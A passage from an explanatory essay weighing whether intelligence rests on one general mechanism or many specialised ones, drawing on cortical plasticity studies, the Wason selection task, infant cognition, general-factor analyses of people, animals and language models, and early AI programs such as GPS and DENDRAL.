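Makin and Krakauer deny that cortex at any age takes on a truly new function. To show that it does, they say, researchers would need to find a new input, a new computation that the normal brain lacks, and behaviour that depends on both. The rewired ferrets had a new input and a new map of tilts. But to pass the tests they only had to detect a light, and auditory cortex already detects signals. This argument slightly understates the ferrets' abilities, because they could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones. Still, nobody tested whether they could use the tilt of a line, which the new map represents. Makin and Krakauer also wonder whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had led to prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning, whose wiring is less like that of visual cortex.

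The extra activity in blind people may come from weak connections that sighted people also have, which grow stronger when the eyes send no signals. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch also activate a supposedly visual reading area. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors of blind Braille readers, which seems to show that they need the visual cortex for touch. But the pulses did more harm there than over the touch area for the reading hand, so it is doubtful that they interfered with touch at all. Such pulses also affect tissue farther away.

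Cats born deaf locate things in their peripheral vision better than hearing cats do. They lost this advantage when researchers switched off, by cooling, an auditory region that normally locates sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference. So the region was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of sound.

Makin and Krakauer's argument about restored sight is less convincing. Some children who have had dense cataracts since birth can see immediately after surgery, even at the age of 12, and experience common visual illusions. Makin and Krakauer argue that this should be impossible if other functions had taken over the visual cortex. But *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* notes that such patients usually still have severe visual impairments, and that each week of delay before surgery leaves their vision less sharp. The cortex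 evidently keeps some of its visual capacity and loses some, which fits either account.

Research since 2023 has strengthened the case for stability in adults. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. Earlier comparisons between amputees and other people had suggested that the brain area for the lips expands into the area for the missing hand, but this did not happen in these three people. A program trained on scans from before the amputation could also identify, reliably above chance, which missing finger a participant was trying to move. But the study provides little evidence about infants, whose brains matter most for the claim about early flexibility.

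In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together at rest, in 475 babies, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, activity in visual areas rises and falls mostly with activity in regions for hearing, touch and movement. In blind adults it does so mostly with activity in prefrontal cortex, as it does in babies' secondary visual areas. The babies' overall pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with that of blind adults and 0.52 with that of sighted adults. The babies' primary visual area was between the blind and sighted patterns.

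This result gives each side some support. The link to prefrontal cortex that blind adults rely on seems to exist at birth, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But a baby's visual cortex is less committed to vision than a sighted adult's, and the babies lacked the finer matching of language areas with language areas that blind adults show. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as a reasonable strict standard, but they doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain why visual cortex responds selectively to language or to harder problems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity* describes the question as still under debate.

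This matters less to the unified view than it may seem. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by proposing that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, which is Mountcastle's idea applied to part of the cortex. They reject the further claim that any patch of cortex can learn any job. Cortical areas could share a procedure without being interchangeable, just as two otherwise identical computers can't do all the same tasks if only one has a camera.

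### Faces, language and hard problems

Parts of the adult brain are clearly specialised. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described a patch on the underside of the brain that responds much more strongly to faces than to houses or other objects. It is in roughly the same place in most people. Another set of regions, usually on the left, responds to spoken, written and signed sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or music.

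Cases of brain damage confirm that these differences matter. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, sometimes including their own, though many can still recognise most objects. After a head injury, a patient known as C.K. recognised faces normally but struggled to recognise everyday objects. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language, can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do long multiplication.

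The adult brain also contains regions that seem far from specialised. John Duncan and other researchers have identified areas in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active as a task gets harder, whether it involves remembering locations, doing sums or ignoring a distraction. Duncan calls this the multiple-demand system. Damage to it tends to lower people's scores on unfamiliar puzzles, roughly in proportion to the tissue lost.

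### How one learning rule can produce many regions

A single learning algorithm can create specialised regions, so their existence doesn't refute Mountcastle. Suppose that two patches of identical tissue, A and B, both receive images of faces and buildings. Patch A happens to get more input from the centre of the gaze, where faces usually fall, so it starts with a response of 6 to faces and 5 to buildings. Patch B gets more input from the edges of the view, so it starts with 5 to faces and 6 to buildings. Each time an image appears, the patch that responds more strongly increases its response to that kind of image by one, and the other patch's response falls by one.

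| | Faces, at start | Buildings, at start | Faces, after 5 of each | Buildings, after 5 of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch A | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Patch B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

Removing patch A would now abolish face recognition but not building recognition, even though both patches ran the same rule. The small initial difference also explains why the face patch would end up in the same place in everyone. In real brains, face regions sit in cortex that responds more to the centre of the visual field, and place regions sit in cortex that responds more to its edges.

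Reading is the clearest real example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until very recently, so evolution can't have built a reading module. Yet literate people have a patch of the brain that responds selectively to written words, again in a similar place across people. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* treats the growth of new specialised areas as a normal part of acquiring skills, and the changes in blind people's brains as another case.

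Experience may be necessary for face regions too. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face developed patches for hands but not for faces. But a case from 2000 counts against the idea that any cortical tissue can learn to recognise faces. Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy called Adam, who suffered brain damage at one day old and still couldn't recognise faces normally at 16, even though he had seen faces all his life and other parts of his cortex had had 16 years to take over.

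Language can adapt better to early brain damage, within limits. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have a stroke around birth have lifelong disabilities, but some with damage on the left side develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. In people without such damage, those areas are already active during language, but less than the ones on the left. These cases suggest that genes determine which areas of cortex are well suited to a function, and that most of the specialisation then comes from learning.

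### Catching cheaters

Supporters of evolved modules also point to behaviour. Nielsen cites human universals, such as music, dance, pronouns and swear words, as evidence that many special behaviours might be inborn. Universals are weak evidence on their own, because shared needs can also produce them. People everywhere make containers, for example, because everyone needs to carry water. Cosmides looked for more specific evidence using the selection task, a reasoning puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

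*Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes a typical version of the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, C, 5 and 4. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 4. An even number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 4. The 5 can't break it, whatever is on the back. Most people choose E, but many also choose the 5 and most leave out the 4. With abstract rules like this one, usually fewer than a quarter of participants get the whole answer right, and often only about a tenth.

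People do much better with some other rules. Samuels and colleagues call the results a "bewildering pattern", because no obvious feature separates the easy versions from the hard ones. Cosmides proposed in 1989 that the easy ones involve social exchange, in which someone may take a benefit only after meeting a requirement. In one of her stories, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of her participants correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Fewer than a quarter succeeded on comparison rules that involved no exchange. Those rules were just as strange as the cassava rule, so familiarity can't explain the difference.

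She then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logic now requires checking the man with the tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Most participants still picked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, which is how to catch a cheat but is logically wrong. This was her best evidence, because it showed that the stories weren't simply helping people to reason logically.

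Critics offered several other explanations:

- **Learned rules about permission.** Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had found in 1985 that about 60 percent of people solve a version that says only that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. It mentions no benefit and nobody to cheat. They argued that people learn a general scheme for permissions from experience.
- **A different question.** Jerry Fodor pointed out that the card puzzle asks whether a rule is true, while the cassava puzzle asks who is breaking a rule that everyone accepts. The second may simply be easier.
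- **Relevance.** Dan Sperber and colleagues got more than half of their participants to solve versions with no social rule at all, by making the exception to the rule easy to think of and worth looking for.
- **Sensible guessing.** Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that if vowels and odd numbers were both rare, turning over the 5 would be an informative choice. People may be treating the puzzle as an experiment instead of a logic exercise.

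Cosmides, Tooby and their colleagues replied with evidence from a patient known as R.M., who had damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social judgement. He got 70 percent of the problems right when the rules concerned safety, such as wearing gloves to handle something dangerous, but only 39 percent when they concerned social exchange. Both kinds of rule have the same logical form and involve a requirement, so the gap is hard to explain with a single scheme for permissions.

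R.M.'s case is good evidence that adults use partly separate mechanisms for the two kinds of rule. It doesn't show that the mechanism for exchange is inborn, because adults have spent decades dealing with people who break promises, and a learned skill such as reading can also depend on particular brain tissue.

### What infants expect of objects

Studies of infants avoid part of this problem, because infants have had less time to learn. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards through half a circle, like a drawbridge. Then they put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer when the screen kept going, although they had already seen that movement many times. Baillargeon later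 found the same result in some infants of three and a half months.

Spelke concluded that people have inborn core knowledge that objects hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another only by contact. Sceptics answer that infants may look longer for simpler reasons, for example because they haven't finished getting used to the familiar movement. An infant of three and a half months has also been awake for about 1,000 hours, which may be enough to learn a good deal about solid objects. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that a network trained to predict missing parts of videos could pick out physically impossible events better than chance, even when it was trained on just one week of video.

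Newly hatched chicks are better evidence for inborn knowledge, because experimenters can control everything the chicks see. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara showed in 2011 that chicks with no experience of hidden objects looked for a missing object behind a screen large enough to conceal it, rather than one that was too small or too low. So at least one species starts life with some expectations about objects. A few such assumptions would speed up learning in any world of solid things, so a general learner could benefit from them too.

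### Should psychologists drop the word "module"?

David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that evolutionary psychologists should give up the term "modularity", because they and Fodor mean different things by it. Fodor asked which mental processes run automatically, regardless of what a person believes or intends. Vision is modular in this sense, unlike deliberate reasoning, because most people still see an optical illusion after someone explains it. Evolutionary psychologists were asking what function each mechanism performs. Pietraszewski and Wertz say that, at the level of function, deliberate reasoning is also made of specialised mechanisms, so there is no unspecialised part of the mind to contrast with modules.

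This explains why people in the debate so often misunderstood each other. Evidence that people can override their suspicion of cheats, for instance, would count against a module in Fodor's sense but wouldn't matter to Cosmides. Dropping the word "module" doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are, how much they share, or where each one got its contents. A system that compares any two quantities and a system that spots cheats both have a function, but the first helps with far more problems.

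### How much the genes can specify

Nielsen's genome calculation limits how much of the brain's content can be inborn. He estimates that 125 million bits of genetic information set human brains apart from chimpanzee brains, which is one bit for every 800,000 of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Even the entire genome, much of which probably does nothing, would supply only one bit for every 17,000 connections, so no plausible correction to his figures would let the genes set the connections individually.

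However, this comparison understates how much can be inborn. A short instruction such as "connect each cell to its thousand nearest neighbours in the next layer" specifies trillions of connections at once. But the genome can't supply a huge amount of independent detail. A person could be born with a general wariness of snakes, but couldn't be born knowing the streets of London, the rules of chess and French vocabulary.

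The patchwork view still fits easily within the limit. Dividing 125 million bits among 5,000 special mechanisms gives each one 25,000 bits, or about 5,000 words of English at Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter. That should be ample for instructions on how to spot a cheat. If 99 percent of the bits went to machinery that the whole brain shares, the rest would still be enough for 50 mechanisms of this size, or for 5,000 hints of 50 words each.

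Babies may need only a simple inborn preference to start learning to recognise faces. Newborns turn towards patterns with two dark blobs above a third, which is a very rough description of a face. Such a preference would fill a baby's view with faces, and a general learning algorithm could learn to recognise them from these examples.

Learning can also create a patchwork of specialised mechanisms. Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns of pieces. Each is a small mechanism specific to chess, and none is inherited.

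## Comparisons across people, animals and AI models

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. If a mind consisted entirely of separate skills, a person's result on one kind of test would be a poor guide to their result on another. A chess master's 50,000 patterns, for example, don't help with vocabulary or mental arithmetic. Spearman explained his finding by a single underlying capacity, a sort of mental energy that every test draws on.

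Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. They summarise it with a general factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for the largest shared part of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also predicts school results, income and health.

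### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests. A correlation of 0 between two of the tests means their scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
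| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

In Spearman's model, each score is a mixture of the general factor and something peculiar to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are therefore enough to work out one loading:

(vocabulary loading)² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

This makes the loading 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory, and multiplying these loadings in pairs reproduces the table. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for. The four shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, and they average 43.5 percent. Real tables never fit this neatly, so psychologists usually add narrower factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, beneath the general one.

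Many studies of animals and AI models use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most. It mixes the variation that the tests share with the variation specific to each test, so it gives higher percentages. The first component accounts for 57 percent of the variation in the table above, but it would account for 25 percent even if the four tests were unrelated.

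A general factor describes a population, not any individual member, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out. If 100 pocket calculators, some with nearly flat batteries, were tested on how many sums, products and square roots they complete in a minute, the results would show a very large general factor, even though the calculators could only do arithmetic.

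### Many processes can produce one factor

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. In his sampling model, the mind has many small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on some of them. With just three processes, A, B and C, which vary equally from person to person, vocabulary might depend on A plus B, arithmetic on B plus C, and puzzles on A plus C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so every correlation is 0.5. Spearman's formula then gives (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, so the general factor accounts for half of the variation in every test, even though no process is involved in all three.

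If a mind instead has 100 processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, and their correlation will again be about 0.5. The correlations would disappear if testers could measure one process at a time, but according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, such tests are impossible to develop.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway updated this idea in 2016 as process overlap theory. They distinguish processes that serve one domain, such as language, from executive processes that nearly every test needs, such as keeping attention on the task. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a strength can make up for a weakness within a domain, but a strong executive process can't make up for a weak one. A person who loses track of instructions will therefore do badly on both verbal and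 spatial puzzles. The theory includes several executive processes, and the general factor summarizes the scores they help to produce.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from explanations, and better reasoning helps the child guess what new words mean. In a simplified, two-ability version of this mutualism model, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other's final level.

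| Child | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Cleo | 20 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Dev | 20 | 20 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The limits have a correlation of zero, but the final scores have a correlation of 0.47, about the average between tests in real people.

Defenders of a single capacity reply that the general factor is stable across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. But Thomson's model predicts this too, since two long sets of tests would draw on nearly all the same processes. Scores from a single date can't distinguish these theories, but following people over time can help. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults with better vocabularies made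 larger gains in reasoning, and that those with better reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts.

If Spearman was right, people building intelligent machines would gain most from finding the one general capacity and strengthening it. Thomson's model suggests building a large stock of small parts that many tasks can reuse, and process overlap theory suggests fixing the weakest executive process first.

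### Mice, monkeys and birds

Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five different learning tasks, such as finding a hidden platform in a pool and telling odours apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variation, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Most bird species tested gave similar results, but song sparrows showed two factors instead of one.

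Comparing species of monkeys and apes is easier than comparing individuals, but the results are harder to interpret because species differ in many ways at once. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* therefore compared individual cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and found a general factor among them as well.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted further tests before anyone treated the statistical factor as a real ability. They also proposed a compromise between the two views, in which some modules develop automatically with fixed contents, while others form through learning and can have almost any content. The patterns a chess master recognizes would be learned modules. A species with more general intelligence would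 build more of its modules by learning.

In a published reply, David Shuker and colleagues objected that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", so the factor doesn't reveal how animals think or what evolution selected. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that many animal tests reward linking a cue with food, so a single factor might reflect this one kind of learning rather than general intelligence.

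The correlations may also be weaker than the percentages suggest. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' cognitive tests in 2020 and found an average of only 0.185. If five tests all correlated at that level, the first principal component would account for

(1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5 = 35 percent

of the variation. This is within the range of 30 to 60 percent that animal studies usually report, and unrelated tests would give 20. So a percentage that looks much like the human one can come from a small set of tests that have little to do with each other.

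### The same analysis for AI models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed only 29 models and found three factors, which it labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

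Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website. Many were near-copies, so they reduced the list to 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, based on human abilities, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

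Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor is stronger in models than in people partly because the tests are more reliable. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions. The tests were also fairly similar, since none involved spatial problems. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or something closer to what a student has learned at school.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models trained only to predict text. The first principal component was roughly an average of the scores on all eight benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Two more, for reasoning and programming, brought the total to 97 percent. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose steadily as developers multiplied the computing power used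 in training. Families differed mainly in how much ability a given amount of computing produced.

These models are now old, but newer ones give much the same result. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI ran the analysis on a more varied set of tests. Krakauer and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported further analyses in 2026, as did Zhu in *One Capability or Many?*, which used leaderboard scores from July of that year.

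| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings separately | 12 | 79% |

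Krakauer also argues that the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. However, the later group contained just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variation, and usually much more.

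### Why the AI factor is so large

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer and larger language models tend to be better at everything, so mixing old with new and small with large inflates the correlations between different abilities.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured the effect of size across 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score predicted by model size. In Zhu's data, release date was closely related to the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range included no drop. Krakauer's figure fell from 90 to 77 percent. A substantial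 factor therefore remains among models of similar size or age.

Kearns found another reason for caution: the number of abilities identified depends partly on a technical choice by the analyst. When he assumed a straight-line relationship between ability and score, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variation. An S-shaped curve is more realistic, because scores can't rise above 100 percent and, on multiple-choice questions, seldom fall below the level of guessing. With that curve, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41 and 37 percent, even before he took the size of the AI models into account.

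It is also debatable whether size should count as a distortion. If one general process improves with more computing power, the unified view predicts that larger models will be better at everything. The patchwork view can predict the same thing, since a larger model has room for more separate skills. The effect of size is real under either view, but it can't be used to decide between them.

Shared training data create a similar problem. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and many are modified versions of the same few models. If a collection contains a lot of both chemistry and law, models trained on it will tend to do well in both, even if the two skills have nothing else in common.

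Developers' choices also affect the pattern of benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, with a "contingent" world, in which developers improve each ability separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers in a contingent world would improve all of these abilities at once, and the benchmark scores would look nearly the same as in a deep world.

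The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer, but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the article calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and the benefits didn't fully extend to mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found the same strengths and weaknesses, though the gap in mathematics had nearly closed in the newest models it covered. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI considers it weak evidence. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer has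 trained for, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

Zhu did something similar with existing benchmarks, hiding one and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step computer tasks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81 percent, but the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. A buyer can therefore learn most of what these benchmarks measure from a model's average score alone.

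Other tests and test-takers give less uniform results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids common falsehoods. One factor explained only 47 percent of the variation, and fitting the data took three. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added people to a table of models. Most people find certain visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. Four separate skills predicted scores withheld from the analysis much better than one did. The table was 94 percent empty, so the exact number of skills is uncertain, but the mismatch between people and models doesn't depend on that number. The strong general factor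 among language models results partly from comparing them only with each other.

### Similar abilities with separate origins

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, avoids some of these problems. Shared training data can't explain similarities between crows and octopuses. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and octopuses learn to open jars. Their last common ancestor, which was also ours, lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues list cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates as lineages in which complex learning evolved separately. They conclude that complex learning evolves relatively easily from a simple nervous system.

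The list makes this look easier than it was. Four of the five lineages are vertebrates, which inherited the same basic brain plan. Counting only the successes also exaggerates the odds, as it does with the famous unifications in physics, because most of the 30 or so major groups of animals never evolved complex learning.

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how much of their brain circuitry evolved separately. Mammals have a layered cortex, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. In both, signals from the eyes and ears pass through a similar sequence of stages, and biologists had long argued over whether both groups inherited this circuit from that ancestor. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked how neurons develop in chicks,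 mice and geckos. They found that the matching circuits form in different places, at different times and from cells with different patterns of gene activity, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them separately.

Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared the cell types in more detail. Birds share most kinds of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other cells' activity, with mammals and reptiles, but many of the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, have diverged. In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found that some bird and mammal neurons still closely resemble each other. Similar circuits therefore evolved separately in birds and mammals, but with many of the same kinds of neuron.

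Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a sheet of sensitive cells, because optics allows few good ways to form a sharp image. The matching circuits in birds and mammals similarly suggest that there are few good ways to process sights and sounds, at least with neurons. This supports the idea that there are general principles of some sort. But the eye is a specialised organ even though it evolved twice, and shared constraints could just as easily produce the same set of separate mechanisms in each lineage.

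Salamon and colleagues also see some support for the patchwork view here. Human brains excel at evolutionarily old tasks, such as vision and navigation, but struggle with long calculations. Salamon and colleagues take this as a sign that people handle new problems by adapting specialised abilities, for example by picturing an abstract idea. Other lineages started from different abilities, so many collections of specialised skills may be able to approximate general intelligence.

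### Brain size

If intelligence follows from a general design, evolution should be able to produce more of it by adding more of the same tissue. If every ability instead needed its own new trick, enlarging a brain would do little good. Salamon and colleagues compare this second case to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple change to the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second. They cite studies in which bigger brains were associated with better performance among people, among rats and across primate species, and count this as evidence for general principles.

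Among people, brain volume is only weakly related to intelligence test scores. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. The relationship is much stronger across primate species, but large-brained species also tend to have a larger number of distinct cortical areas. Their brains therefore differ from small ones in structure as well as size, and the extra areas may well be new specialised parts.

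Volume is also a crude measure. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a hundredth of a human brain, but contains about two billion tightly packed neurons, and ravens do well on many tests designed for apes. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, despite being twice as heavy.

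## The record of AI engineering since the 1950s

Engineers can test an assumption about intelligence by building a program around it and seeing how well it works, whereas nobody can give an elephant a denser cortex to see whether it becomes more intelligent. Most AI engineers favoured general methods in the 1950s and specific knowledge in the 1970s and 1980s. Since about 2012, most have favoured general methods again.

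### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon assumed that people use the same few methods on very different problems, and that a computer could use them too. In 1956 they had a program that proved theorems in logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the method of solving problems separate from the facts about any one problem. The user supplied a starting state, a goal, a list of allowed moves, and a table of which moves reduce which differences.

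GPS used means-ends analysis. The program finds the most important difference between the current state and the goal, then picks a move that would reduce it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For example, GPS solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a large, a medium and a small disc are stacked on peg A and must be moved to peg C, one at a time, without putting a bigger disc on a smaller one. The user tells the program that bigger discs matter more.

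1. The large disc isn't on C, and it can't move because the other two are on top of it. The program sets itself the goal of getting the medium disc to B.
2. The small disc blocks the medium one. The program moves the small disc to C and then the medium disc to B.
3. Now the small disc is in the large one's way on C. The program moves it to B and then moves the large disc to C.
4. The biggest remaining difference is that the medium disc isn't on C. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C.

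That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had tried GPS on eleven kinds of problem, including parsing sentences and integrating formulas, but only on small examples.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well, because once the large disc is on C, it never has to move again. On a Rubik's cube, a turn that puts one piece right usually disturbs several others, so a program can't remove the differences one by one and has to search instead. If there are ten possible moves at each step and the solution is 20 steps long, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. At a million sequences a second, that would take about three million years. A computer a million times faster could search only six steps deeper in the same time.

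People also did much of the work before the program started. They had to choose the states, the moves and the order of importance, and in the Hanoi example the hint that bigger discs matter more contains most of the solution. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) addressed the problem of how to state a task. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell then spent much of his career trying to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs, ending with a system called Soar.

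The General Problem Solver (GPS) is good evidence that one method can apply to many kinds of problem. It also shows that a method can apply to almost any problem and still be too weak to solve large ones.

### Knowledge instead of power

By the early 1970s, opinion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shifted. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) described two research strategies. The Power strategy is to look for faster hardware or better general methods of search and deduction. The Knowledge strategy, which they preferred, is to look for better ways to store and use many particular facts and procedures.

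Their colleague Ira Goldstein made the same case with Papert in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977). Goldstein and Papert recalled the field's early hope for a few simple, powerful techniques and said that uniform search had turned out "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems. They compared "John tickled the girl with the feather" with "John tickled the girl with the funny nose". The two sentences have the same grammar, but even a five-year-old knows that John probably used the feather to tickle her and that the nose probably belongs to the girl. A listener can't work this out from general rules of grammar and has to know about feathers and noses.

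SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for talking about a simulated table of toy blocks, was the showpiece of the Knowledge strategy. When told to put one block on another, it set goals of clearing the first block's top, finding a space, grasping the block and moving the arm. GPS had used the same backward reasoning, but for SHRDLU Winograd wrote a special procedure for each step. SHRDLU could explain why it had picked up a particular block, but it could talk only about blocks.

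At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum had reached similar conclusions from work in chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, stated them as the Knowledge Principle: a system performs well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Their first example was DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, they listed how many structures remained possible as the program received more information.

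| Source of knowledge | Structures left |
| --- | --- |
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer | 1,284,792 |
| Chemical first principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 |

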